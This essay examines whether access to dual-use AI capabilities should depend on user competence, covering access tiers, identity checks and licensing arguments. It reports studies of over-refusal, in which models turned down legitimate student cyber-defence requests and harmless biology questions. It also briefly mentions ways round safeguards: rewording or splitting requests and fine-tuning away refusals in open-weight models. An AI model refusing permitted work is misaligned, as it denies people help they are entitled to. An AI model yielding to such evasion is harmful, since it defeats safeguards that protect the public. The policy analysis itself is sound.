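# Should Access to Powerful AI Capabilities Depend on the User's Competence?

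## How access to AI capabilities is restricted

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence let the public use most of their models' abilities but restrict some. These are mainly large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. Anyone with an account can ask one to draft a letter or explain a theorem. For certain abilities, especially in hacking and biology, developers such as the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI now want to know who the user is before they let the model help. Whether they should also consider the user's skill is an open question.

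### Dual-use capabilities

These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. For example, a model can search a program's source code for a flaw that would let an outsider take over the machine. Maintainers who want to repair the program and intruders who want to break in do the same work until they find the flaw. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, points out that broadly restricting such methods can therefore slow defenders and weaken the security the restriction was meant to protect.

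*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of software that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads among people. These predictions guide vaccine development, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous variant.

A developer that cannot tell its users apart must give a capability that has both beneficial and harmful uses to everybody or to nobody. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this the dual-use dilemma. Training a separate model for each class of user would be the cleanest solution, but it is expensive, so the paper proposes a single model that keeps hazardous subjects (virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, in one experiment) in separable parts. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer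 than the leading models. Commercial practice is cruder. OpenAI, for instance, mainly gives the security workers it has approved "reduced refusals" on models that other customers also use.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can treat users differently only if it controls the computers that run the model. A hosted model runs on computers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company. Users send requests through a website, or programs send them through an application programming interface (API), and only the answers come back. Because the company knows which account sent each request, it can keep records, set limits, loosen a filter for one customer and close another's account.

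The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall the weights once copies exist, and that a user can undo the model's refusals with a little further training (fine-tuning). A developer may ask for identification before a download, but anyone who gets the weights can pass them on to people who were never checked. Restricting access user by user therefore works only for hosted models.

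Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, one protection that remains when others obtain a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues think this is promising, at least for broad fields of knowledge. However, it is poorly suited to restricting access by competence, because it takes the ability away from vaccine researchers along with everyone else.

### Safeguards, and the honest work they stop

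*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Developers of hosted models use two main kinds. They train the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them, then write attacks meant to trick it (jailbreaks) and train it to withstand those. They also add classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks harmful. Companies combine these safeguards because each one sometimes fails, but users still sometimes get a forbidden answer by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

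All these safeguards rely on the text of a request, which is a poor guide to who wrote it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, because the students' task was defence. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers that gave only vague advice as refusals. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It reached 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for those about analysing hostile software, while no requests about reading logs were refused.

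Requests in which students said they were on the defending team were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for requests without that statement. Some of that gap could arise because students justified themselves only when a request was sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the same tasks to remove the statement, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statement itself caused some of the refusals.

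The models date from 2024, so the percentages don't necessarily describe current ones. The underlying problem is more lasting, because impostors also claim to be security researchers, and a model that believed every such claim would be easy to fool. For a user's standing to count, the developer needs evidence of it from outside the conversation.

Newer models show a similar trade-off in biology. For *BioTIER* (2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues had fifteen specialists write 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 on harmless biology that it should answer, then tested 52 models on them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the risky questions (96.4%) but also answered the smallest share of the harmless ones (76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%). DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, refused 5.6% of the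 risky questions. The harmless questions that the strictest models refused were mostly closely related to dangerous subjects, so a virologist would presumably encounter these refusals often and a botany teacher seldom would.

Some of this is inaccuracy that developers can reduce. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky questions to refusing 73.5%, while still answering almost as many of the harmless ones. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers stop banning whole topics and instead weigh how much an answer would contribute to an attack against how much it would help a defender. They would also consider how often legitimate users need that kind of help, and disregard what the user says about motives.

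Classifying requests more accurately would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Of the 398 risky questions in *BioTIER*, 149 concern topics such as general methods of virus engineering, which Marshall and colleagues would have models discuss with verified scientists but not with the public. A classifier could interpret such a question correctly and still not have enough information to decide whether to allow it, because that depends on who is asking.

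### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter he wrote at the University of Oxford, introduced the term for offering an AI capability under conditions. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. It must prevent the user from doing harm with the system, whether deliberately or by accident, and from getting round the limits by modifying or reproducing the system. OpenAI was already offering one of its models this way. Shevlane also saw the practice as part of a pattern wider than AI, and cites laboratories that make DNA to order and have to screen customers' requests.

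A developer can build restrictions on harmful use into the software or into the procedure for granting access. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients can remove medical text from the training data, or it can vet users and reject anyone who wants diagnoses. To prevent modification and copying, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, protects those servers against theft, and limits the number of queries so that nobody can train an imitation on the answers. Both sets of controls are necessary because people can misuse a dual-use system as it is, and they can also rework a system built purely for good purposes to serve bad ones.

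Shevlane argues for lending AI models rather than publishing them, because a model is both a file and a tool. If a developer can control only how much of the file to disclose, users end up knowing either too little to run the model or enough to do what they like with it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't run it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A developer that gives access only to the tool can permit some uses and not others, and can revoke access later. In a shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane stresses the importance of being able to revoke access to a technology whose harms tend to become clear only after it has spread too far to withdraw.

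He considers ways to do the same for a model that runs on the user's own computer, such as software keys that expire or encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret code. He thinks these are less secure than hosting, and they don't let the developer see what the user is doing.

The chapter's main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users. OpenAI generally allowed some uses, forbade others such as spam, and reviewed the rest case by case. The chapter mentions different tiers for different kinds of user only briefly, as something a developer could try. By late 2026, such tiers were established practice for hacking capabilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers for security workers, and OpenAI had two above its standard access. Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that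 safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

### From open download to invitation only

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders six ways of releasing a model from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects the choice between open and closed as a false one, and also distinguishes downloads available to anyone from gated downloads.

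Scales of this sort mostly measure how much of a model is released, but Carter and Butchello also consider who may have it. They sort biological tools into four levels of risk. Above the lowest level, the requirements for obtaining the full model are effectively one step stricter than those for hosted access. The top level includes, for example, a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data. To obtain its weights, a scientist would need a specific project that requires them, but a hosted version would require only a reason for access. One level down, hosted users need only be identifiable and have a legitimate affiliation.

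Developers facing similar risks have restricted access to different degrees. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for wide release and gave it to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI added access tiers, in which users who pass stricter verification get stronger capabilities. Tiers can admit more users, and they also let outsiders try to qualify by meeting set conditions, which an invitation-only release does not. Anthropic has since adopted tiers for its later Mythos models, and even individuals can apply for the lowest.

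| Form of access | What the user has to do | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | DeepSeek R1, a language model | Bengio and colleagues |
| Open hosted access | Nothing beyond using the interface | The public version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins | Carter and Butchello |
| Open registration | Give an institutional email address and accept the terms | GISAID, a database of virus genomes | Carter and Butchello |
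| Gated download | Show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation | The weights of AlphaFold 3 | Carter and Butchello |
| Access tier | Apply, prove identity and describe the work | Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers | Anthropic |
| Invitation only | Wait for the developer to choose | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Axios |

Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some work that their tier allows. In every row of the table, the supplier sets the terms of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators set them instead, with tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work.

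### Licences and weaker forms of permission

Proposals for restricting access to AI use several easily confused terms from older kinds of regulation. An access tier is a level of access with its own entry conditions and permitted uses. Registration records who obtained something and why, without testing whether they are fit to use it. A certificate shows that its holder has passed an organisation's test, but people without one may still do the same work. A licence is an authority's permission to do something otherwise forbidden, such as driving a car, given on proof that set conditions have been met. (A software licence is different: it sets the terms for copying a program.) In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a supplier establishes who a customer is and watches for use that does not fit that customer. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), exporters of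 AI chips use KYC mostly to check that a buyer is not a front for someone under restrictions.

Registration and know-your-customer (KYC) checks don't assess a user's skill, and a certificate may assess only skill. Shevlane's definition covers accidental as well as deliberate harm, so either check alone could leave a gap. A competence test might exclude unskilled users but admit an expert who intends harm. An identity check might deter that expert but would admit the unskilled users.

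## What a user can be asked to show

Before it opens a restricted capability to a user, a supplier can ask about at least seven things: skill, identity, affiliation, purpose, authority over the system or material involved, trustworthiness and secure handling of the account. Schemes often combine several of these under a word such as "trusted". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), for example, describes the company's programme for security workers as "an identity and trust-based framework". Separating the requirements is useful because a user can meet one and fail another, and each guards against a different harm.

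### Identity and affiliation

Identity means which real person or organisation is behind an account. For a person, the usual evidence is a government photo ID, often matched to a live selfie, and for a company it is a registration number. This evidence is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, because investigators can trace an attack to a person and the supplier can recognise someone it has banned. Some people who know this will presumably behave better, but the supplier can learn almost nothing from a user's identity about what they will do. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user, and values it mainly for the records it creates and for deterrence.

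Affiliation is a recognised relationship with an organisation, such as a job or a university place. A work email address is weak evidence of affiliation, and a call to the organisation is better. Requiring affiliation guards against users whom nobody supervises. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes making it the basis of access to biological AI tools. Researchers would apply through their university or company, which would confirm their role and vouch for the proposed use. Institutions could also sponsor people they don't employ, such as independent researchers. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tools could lose access for all its staff.

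Feldman and colleagues argue that this would inconvenience few serious users, because most biological designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, and laboratories belong to institutions. The argument is much weaker for hacking, which needs only a computer. Carter and Butchello warn that even in biology, measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions.

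### Purpose and authority

A legitimate purpose is a lawful task that requires the capability. The user's own word is weak evidence, since an impostor can say the same thing. A grant document or a colleague's confirmation of the project is better evidence.

The supplier can also compare the stated purpose with what the user later does. Feldman and colleagues describe two users whose designs resemble viral proteins. One said they were developing an influenza vaccine, and the other said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes. The software flags both, and a human reviewer lets the vaccine developer continue but investigates the other user. This check catches use that plainly doesn't fit the stated purpose, but it would miss a liar who had chosen a more suitable story.

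Authority is permission to work on a particular system or material, from someone entitled to give it. It is separate from purpose. Testing a hospital's defences is a legitimate purpose, but doing it without the hospital's agreement is breaking in. OpenAI's terms for security workers forbid unauthorised access but allow authorised security testing. Good evidence would be written permission from the system's owner that states what the user may test and when. In biology, companies that make DNA to order often ask for a biosafety officer's signature if the order resembles part of a pathogen, according to Carter and Butchello.

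Permission can also depend on the particular action. A 2023 essay in TIME proposed qualifications for AI users, modelled on those in the American military. It pointed out that a naval officer qualified to release weapons must still ask the captain before launching certain types.

### Trustworthiness and secure handling

Trustworthiness is the likelihood that a user will deal honestly with the supplier and won't use the capability to harm others. No document shows this directly, so suppliers rely on signs such as references and background checks. To reduce guesswork, Feldman and colleagues propose that suppliers follow banks in refusing customers on official lists. Suppliers would exclude people and organisations on American sanctions, terrorism and export-control lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. These rules are easy to apply consistently, but they only stop people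 whom a government has already identified.

Secure handling means preventing other people from using the access. The evidence a user can show is mostly technical, such as a hardware security key or software passwords that expire within days. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing and spoofing among the obstacles to verified access in biology. An identity check connects a person to an account when they join, but it can't show who is using the account a month later. A hardware key helps, but it works better against thieves than against a user who lends the key to a friend.

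### The parts of competence

*What is competence?*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes competence as a combination of training, skills, experience and knowledge, and the ability to apply them to perform a task safely. It says the level required depends on the work, so an office worker doesn't need the safety competence of someone on a construction site. By the same reasoning, a user is competent to use a powerful AI model only for particular tasks. A programmer might be competent to have a model search source code for flaws but not to have it test a network that hospital patients depend on.

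Competence in this sense has three parts, and a user can have one without the others. The first is technical skill, the ability to do the task and to notice when the model is wrong. An examination or a record of past work can show much of this.

Safe practice is the habit of working in ways that limit the damage if something fails, such as making a backup and staying within agreed limits. *Rail staff competence*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, says that competence may include a willingness to follow agreed rules and procedures. This is close to trustworthiness, but an honest person can still be careless. The best evidence of safe practice comes from people who have seen the user work. Carter and Butchello suggest a training module on preventing misuse for users of the riskier biological tools. Completing it would show that users had been taught the rules, but not that they followed them.

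Judgement is knowing when to go ahead, when to stop and when to ask for help. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines a competent person as someone who, among other things, recognises their own limitations and is willing to point them out.

Medical teachers face a similar question when they decide whether to let a student treat a patient alone. Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018), in *When to trust our learners?*, asked eight medical and nine veterinary teachers in Utrecht what they would need to know before letting a learner do a procedure alone, such as a lumbar puncture or a caesarean section on a cow. The medical teachers gave the highest rank to knowing when the procedure was appropriate, and the veterinary teachers gave it to theoretical knowledge. Both groups also wanted to watch the learner do the procedure, and to know how often the learner had done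 it before and with how much supervision.

Duijn and colleagues conclude that a single assessment on a single occasion can't justify this kind of trust. Their study records the opinions of seventeen teachers but doesn't test whether those opinions predict safe work. Still, an online examination would miss much of what these teachers look for.

### Mistakes and misuse

Competence matters most for harm that nobody intended. Suppose a new employee tells an AI agent to test every device on a hospital's network, unaware that some old equipment crashes when a program probes it. *Human factors*, by Australia's offshore energy safety regulator NOPSEMA, would class this as a mistake, meaning the plan was wrong for the situation. It says that people with less knowledge and experience may be more prone to mistakes, and that employers can reduce them by making sure staff are competent.

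Other errors have little to do with competence. Typing 0.31 instead of 0.13 is a slip, and *Understanding human failure*, a British training sheet on workplace safety, warns that even the most experienced and best-trained people make slips. NOPSEMA recommends checklists, independent checks and fewer distractions. An expert who enters the wrong network address would likewise benefit more from a confirmation prompt than from a harder entrance exam.

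People also break rules on purpose without wanting to hurt anyone. HPOG's *Managing Human Failures*, which reproduces British safety guidance, calls any deliberate departure from a rule or procedure a violation. A security tester who skips a backup to save an hour commits a violation in this sense. More training would probably do little to prevent this, since he already knows the rule.

In deliberate misuse, the user wants the harm or accepts it as a consequence of pursuing another goal. The TIME essay proposed vetting to reduce the risk from bad actors and training to reduce the risk from well-meaning people who don't understand the technology. It conceded that qualifications might do no more than complicate matters for people intent on harm.

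A test of skill can reduce deliberate misuse or make it worse. It keeps out unskilled attackers, who may be the ones a capable model would help most, but it admits skilled ones, who can correct the model's errors and finish whatever it can't do. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) expected misuse of such tools to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. It also expected easier tools to bring in less skilled people later, and they are the only group a skill test guards against.

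Skilled professionals sometimes turn to crime. The US Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026) describes three men in the cybersecurity industry who used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They extorted about $1.2 million from one victim in 2023. One negotiated on behalf of companies under attack and passed their confidential information to the attackers to push up the ransom. All three pleaded guilty. A scheme that checked only identity, employer and skill would probably have admitted them.

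### Five invented users

Five invented users show how the criteria work. All want unsupervised use of a model that is very good at hacking.

The skilled criminal works for a security firm, holds a respected certificate and has no convictions. He plans to extort money from one of the firm's former customers. The honest beginner joined a hospital's IT department last month, and her manager has asked her to test the appointment system. The expert with no employer works from home, finding flaws in free software and reporting them to its maintainers. The careless professional tests customers' systems with their written permission. He is good at finding flaws, but he skips backups and carries on after the agreed hours. The defender runs the computers of a small water company. Intruders are in the network on a Saturday night, and she has never applied for special access.

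The expert and the defender should get access, and the criminal should not. The beginner and the careless professional shouldn't work unsupervised, but both could do useful work if someone checked it. The table shows who would get access if the supplier checked each criterion once, when the user applied, and checked trustworthiness by searching exclusion lists.

| Criterion checked | Skilled criminal | Honest beginner | Expert with no employer | Careless professional | Defender in mid-attack |
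|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct result* | *Out* | *Out* | *In* | *Out* | *In* |
| Identity | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | In | In (wrong) | In |
| Affiliation | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) | In (wrong) | In |
| Legitimate purpose | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | In | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) |
| Authority | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | In | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) |
| Trustworthiness | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | In | In (wrong) | In |
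| Secure handling | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | In | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) |
| Competence: technical skill only | In (wrong) | Out | In | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) |
| Competence: skill, safe practice and judgement | In (wrong) | Out | In | Out | Out (wrong) |
| All seven criteria | In (wrong) | Out | Out (wrong) | Out | Out (wrong) |

The criminal gains access every time because his name, job and skill are real, and he lies only about his purpose. His firm's contracts prove that he has authority over some systems, but a check when he applies can't show that he will keep to those systems.

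The beginner meets every criterion except competence. Her employer has approved the work and she means well, but she doesn't yet know what could go wrong. The careless professional would pass an examination, so the supplier would have to ask people who have watched him work. His employer might not answer frankly, because it wants him to have the tool.

The expert lacks only an affiliation. He has authority because he works on his own copies of the software, and the maintainers he has dealt with can describe how he works.

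The defender doesn't have time for every check. Software can quickly check a photo ID, a company email address and an exclusion list, but a human reviewer has to confirm her purpose and authority. Anthropic, for example, aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier in two days. She also doesn't own a security key. She might well pass a competence test, but she can't take one that night. If the supplier accepted her claim without checking, intruders could claim the same emergency, perhaps from the company's own email accounts.

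Requiring competence in the full sense produces two errors, fewer than any other rule in the table. The low count partly reflects the choice of users, since two of them are dangerous only because of how they work. Both errors are serious, because the supplier gives access to an extortionist and refuses it to someone under attack. Requiring all seven criteria produces three errors, because it still admits the extortionist, who has the best paperwork of the five users, and also excludes the expert.

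### Combinations that do better

Testing only for competence therefore fails for both the criminal and the defender, and adding more entry conditions doesn't fix this. A better scheme would check different things at different times and accept one kind of evidence in place of another.

Suppliers can reasonably require every user to verify their identity and show secure handling, because later checks depend on both. Feldman and colleagues point out that a supplier has to monitor use to catch gradual misuse, and has to know who its users are to attribute what it finds.

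Against the criminal, the most useful additional requirement is that the owner of each live system confirm the user's permission to work on it. The criminal has no permission from his former customer, so the supplier could block the attack if it noticed the target. But this requirement leaves a large gap, because anyone can search their own copy of a popular program for flaws at home, as the expert does, and a flaw found there will usually exist in everyone else's copy too. For that kind of work, the supplier can rely only on monitoring and the threat of tracing the user. OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* concedes that asking for identification and a professional use won't prevent all misuse.

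The beginner's competence could determine how much she may do alone, rather than whether she gets access. Teaching hospitals already do this. Learners treat patients under supervision and gain independence as their teachers see them do it well. The beginner could use the model on a test copy of the appointment system and ask an experienced colleague to approve any work on the real one. Software could place similar limits on the careless professional by blocking a test until a backup exists and stopping it when the agreed hours end.

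An expert without an employer needs a substitute for one. An institution could sponsor him, as Feldman and colleagues propose, or the supplier could accept a record of flaws he found that maintainers have confirmed and fixed.

The defender needs most of the checks to happen before the emergency. Her company could enrol, list its systems and name the people who may switch on access during an attack. If it hasn't enrolled, the supplier could still run the quick checks and offer help that would be of little use to an impostor, such as interpreting logs and removing hostile software. She would get less help than if her company had enrolled, and small companies with one overworked administrator are probably the least likely to enrol.

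## The argument for licensing users

Most countries forbid people to drive or practise medicine until they show they can do it safely. Supporters of licensing AI users would extend this rule to powerful models. In *Licensing Parents* (1980), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette set out the reasoning behind such rules to argue that parents should need a licence too. Few people have accepted that conclusion, but his conditions for licensing an activity are clear enough to apply to AI.

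### When an activity should need a licence

According to LaFollette, societies license drivers because driving is "potentially harmful to others", doing it safely takes "a certain competence", and there is "a moderately reliable procedure" for identifying who has it. He considers it "theoretically desirable" to regulate any activity that is dangerous and requires competence, but concludes that the state should do so only if a reliable test also exists. If the tests are bad enough, he thinks the state should stop regulating until it has better ones.

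The tests don't have to be perfect. LaFollette accepts that some good drivers freeze during the test, that some bad drivers are lucky, and that tests can miss parts of competence such as a sense of responsibility. He adds in a footnote that the accuracy required depends on the stakes. The test should be extremely accurate if the activity could do only a little harm and licensing would constrain people heavily, but it can be considerably less reliable if the harm could be very great and the constraint is minor. He doesn't discuss cases where the harm and the constraint are both large. For example, a security researcher who failed a test might lose her livelihood, but the capability she wanted could be used to disable a hospital.

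Even a fairly good test can make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them are incompetent, and the test judges 90% of each group correctly. Ten incompetent people pass and 90 competent people fail, so half of the 180 who fail are competent. LaFollette would let people reapply easily and repeatedly. If errors were purely random, about 899 of the 900 competent applicants would pass within three attempts, but so would about 27 of the 100 incompetent ones.

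Predicting how people will behave is harder than testing what they can do. LaFollette cites a Nashville General Hospital questionnaire that put 20% of interviewees in a "risk group". Over the next year, major breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as in the low-risk group. But if everyone else counted as low-risk, 44% to 50% of the breakdowns still happened in families who would have passed.

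Pušić (2016), in *A Non-Ethical Argument Against Parental Licensing*, reports a related objection by the philosopher Frisch. Licences for doctors and lawyers show whether someone can do the work now, whereas a parental licence would depend on a prediction of how someone will behave as a parent. A skill test for AI users would be like a medical licence in this respect. Vetting users for bad intentions would be more like a parental licence, so the comparison with driving and medicine supports vetting less well.

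### The argument applied to AI

LaFollette's reasoning can be restated for a dual-use capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. It then needs five premises:

1. Using the capability can seriously harm other people.
2. Using it safely takes a certain competence, so requiring competence would prevent much of the harm.
3. A moderately reliable procedure can establish who has that competence.
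4. Governments or suppliers can enforce the restriction, so people without a licence can't easily get the same capability another way.
5. The benefits of the restriction outweigh its costs, including the cost to competent people whom it keeps out.

If all five premises hold for a capability, its users should need a licence. Premises 1 to 3 come from LaFollette, though he assumes the second half of premise 2 without stating it. He was writing about harm caused by incompetence, whereas much of the harm people fear from AI is deliberate.

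Premises 4 and 5 are mostly implicit in the 1980 paper. LaFollette treats enforcement as the last of five practical objections. He says that if protecting children is important enough, we can surely find a reasonable way to enforce the rule, and that we should assume so unless someone shows otherwise. This is easier to assume about parents than about AI, because a child is hard to hide for long, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it unseen and copy it for others.

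LaFollette's 2010 version of the conditions, as quoted by Pušić, replaces the third condition, that there be a reliable test, with a requirement that the programme's benefits "outweigh any theoretical reasons against it". Pušić treats this as a matter of costs and benefits, and argues that parental licensing fails it.

*Licensing Parents Revisited*, the 2010 version, also fits AI less well because it justifies licensing as protection for people who are highly vulnerable to those who are supposed to serve them, such as patients and legal clients. A careless hacking test may harm the tester's clients, but a computer worm or an engineered virus would mostly harm strangers. The 1980 version, which emphasizes drivers and harm to "others", is therefore the better basis for licensing AI users.

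LaFollette is open to alternatives to a strict ban on unlicensed parents. In 1980 he said he would accept tax incentives for licensed parents and closer scrutiny of the rest, if these protected children adequately. By 2010 he favoured tax breaks for licence holders and no punishment for anyone else. An AI company could similarly offer everyone the ordinary model and refuse fewer requests from licence holders, much as OpenAI does for approved security workers.

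### Proposals to qualify or license AI users

The TIME essay mentioned earlier, *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military* (2023), is by Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They observe that the American military entrusts extremely powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30. Service members have to complete courses, apprenticeships or oral examinations before they may drive a ship or fire a weapon. The requirements depend on how complicated and lethal the system is and how much authority the user will have. Because qualified people still get tired, bored and stressed, they also work from checklists and standard procedures.

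Military units have to qualify as well as individuals. An aircraft carrier and its group of pilots must show that they can operate together, even if every pilot is already qualified. Probasco and Murdick suggest similar qualifications for organisations that use AI in critical functions. They would also reserve especially consequential decisions for people with specific authority to make them, so knowing how to use a system would not be enough.

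For some capabilities, such as designing custom biological agents, each user could have a unique identifier, like a driving licence number, so that courts, police and professional bodies could trace misuse. Probasco and Murdick want governments and professional societies to begin by collecting reports of harm from AI and running pilot schemes in different places.

Their proposal deals with more kinds of failure than an examination would. Checklists could help the careless professional who skips backups, and an organisation's qualification could depend on whether it supervises its beginners. But the comparison with the military is weakest on enforcement, because a user who fails to qualify might find another model, while a sailor can't obtain another warship. Probasco and Murdick acknowledge that the military has a unique ability to enforce such rules. They expect civilian organisations to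 adopt them because of regulation, economic incentives or evidence that they are good for business. They also concede that qualifications could create barriers, make the field less diverse and add bureaucracy, but they don't estimate how large these effects would be. They reply that regulating only the technology would also be slow and bureaucratic, and would never be sufficient.

A more literal version of the idea is an "AI driver's licence". Its proponents would require users of any advanced AI system to hold one and suppliers to check that they did. There would be a single class of licence, and applicants would study safety and ethics for perhaps five to twelve hours, pass an online test and show identification, with no background check. An international body such as the standards organisation ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and national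 governments would penalise suppliers and issuers that broke the rules. A licence would last indefinitely unless new models required more training.

This would cost much less than a medical qualification, which helps with premise 5, but it would establish less about the user's competence. A single class also fits poorly with competence that varies from task to task. The proponents expect the cheapest and most convenient issuers to succeed, and don't seem troubled that this gives issuers a reason to make the test easy. They would also define advanced systems by the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act. That category includes systems used in hiring and credit scoring, so a recruiter might need the same licence as someone looking for software flaws.

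Proponents present the licence as one of several layers of protection, and admit that users might turn to suppliers abroad. One critic objected that any licence ultimately rests on the threat of force. The critic also predicted that committees and pressure groups would fill the test with arbitrary rules, that companies would use it against competitors, and that an international body would give China and Russia a vote on what software other people may have. If these political predictions are right, the test might not measure competence.

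Licensing also allows an authority to impose continuing duties. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, which is about licensing developers, considers the expectations placed on a licence holder even more informative than the control over entry. The military model has many such duties, while the driver's licence has few, since holders study once and may never be assessed again.

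In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain propose basing access on need and accountability, with no test of skill. Anyone could use systems meant for learning, even anonymously. Users of more capable systems for research and development might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. The most capable systems would be available only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need, and the supplier would record how these organisations use them and could withdraw access.

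An independent body would place each system in one of the three tiers. It would rate the system's capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these ratings would apply:

$$T=\max\{T_C,T_A,T_D,T_S\}$$

A developer therefore couldn't put a powerful system in the open tier by calling it educational. A system that can act for long periods without supervision could end up in the top tier even if its other ratings were moderate.

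Toh and Jain's scheme doesn't need premises 2 and 3, because it makes an identifiable party answer for each use, whether skilled or not. It still requires that the harm be serious, the restriction enforceable and the drawbacks acceptable. They concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that restricting the best systems concentrates power. Another drawback is that the scheme sorts whole systems rather than particular abilities, so the leading general-purpose models would presumably fall in the top tier, even for someone who only wanted an essay corrected.

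### Mill's register of poisons

The idea of making buyers accountable without first judging their fitness is much older. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asks how far a state may restrict the sale of poisons. If people used poison only for murder, he says, banning it would be right. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects them too.

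Mill opposes always requiring a doctor's certificate, because this would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. He prefers what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", evidence that people create in advance in case of a later dispute, such as witnesses' signatures on a contract. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact kind and quantity of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also need to bring a third person. These rules would cause honest buyers little trouble but make it much harder for poisoners to avoid detection.

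Mill has another reason to favour such a register over a licence. He thinks governments can abuse the power to prevent crime far more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. An official who grants licences, unlike a clerk who keeps a register, decides who is fit to buy, and could use that power against people the government dislikes.

A doctor's certificate is evidence of need more than of skill, but Mill discusses tests of skill later in the chapter. He would let anyone take public examinations and give certificates to all who pass. The examinations would be voluntary, and nobody could be shut out of a profession for lacking a certificate, because he thinks the power to exclude people is too dangerous for governments to have. This position is consistent, but it would rule out medical licensing as most countries now practise it. LaFollette similarly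 argues that anyone who rejects all licensing would have to reject it for doctors and drivers too.

Mill accepts some restrictions. He would allow a person convicted of violence while drunk to be penalised for merely getting drunk again, so he might also accept barring people who had misused an AI model from further use. He would also let only people of known respectability sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would withdraw a seller's licence if the premises repeatedly caused disorder. According to Brookings, England had licensed alehouses since 1552. An equivalent policy for AI would license the companies that host dangerous capabilities and require them to keep records, but leave their customers free to buy.

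The comparison with poison is weaker for accidents. Mill says an adult who wants to cross a bridge that is dangerous, but not certain to collapse, should be warned and then allowed to decide. He would also require a warning label on poison. But the person on the bridge risks mainly their own life, while a beginner who runs an AI agent on a hospital's network puts patients at risk. Mill's reason for letting people take their own risks doesn't cover the beginner's case, which is the kind LaFollette's argument fits best.

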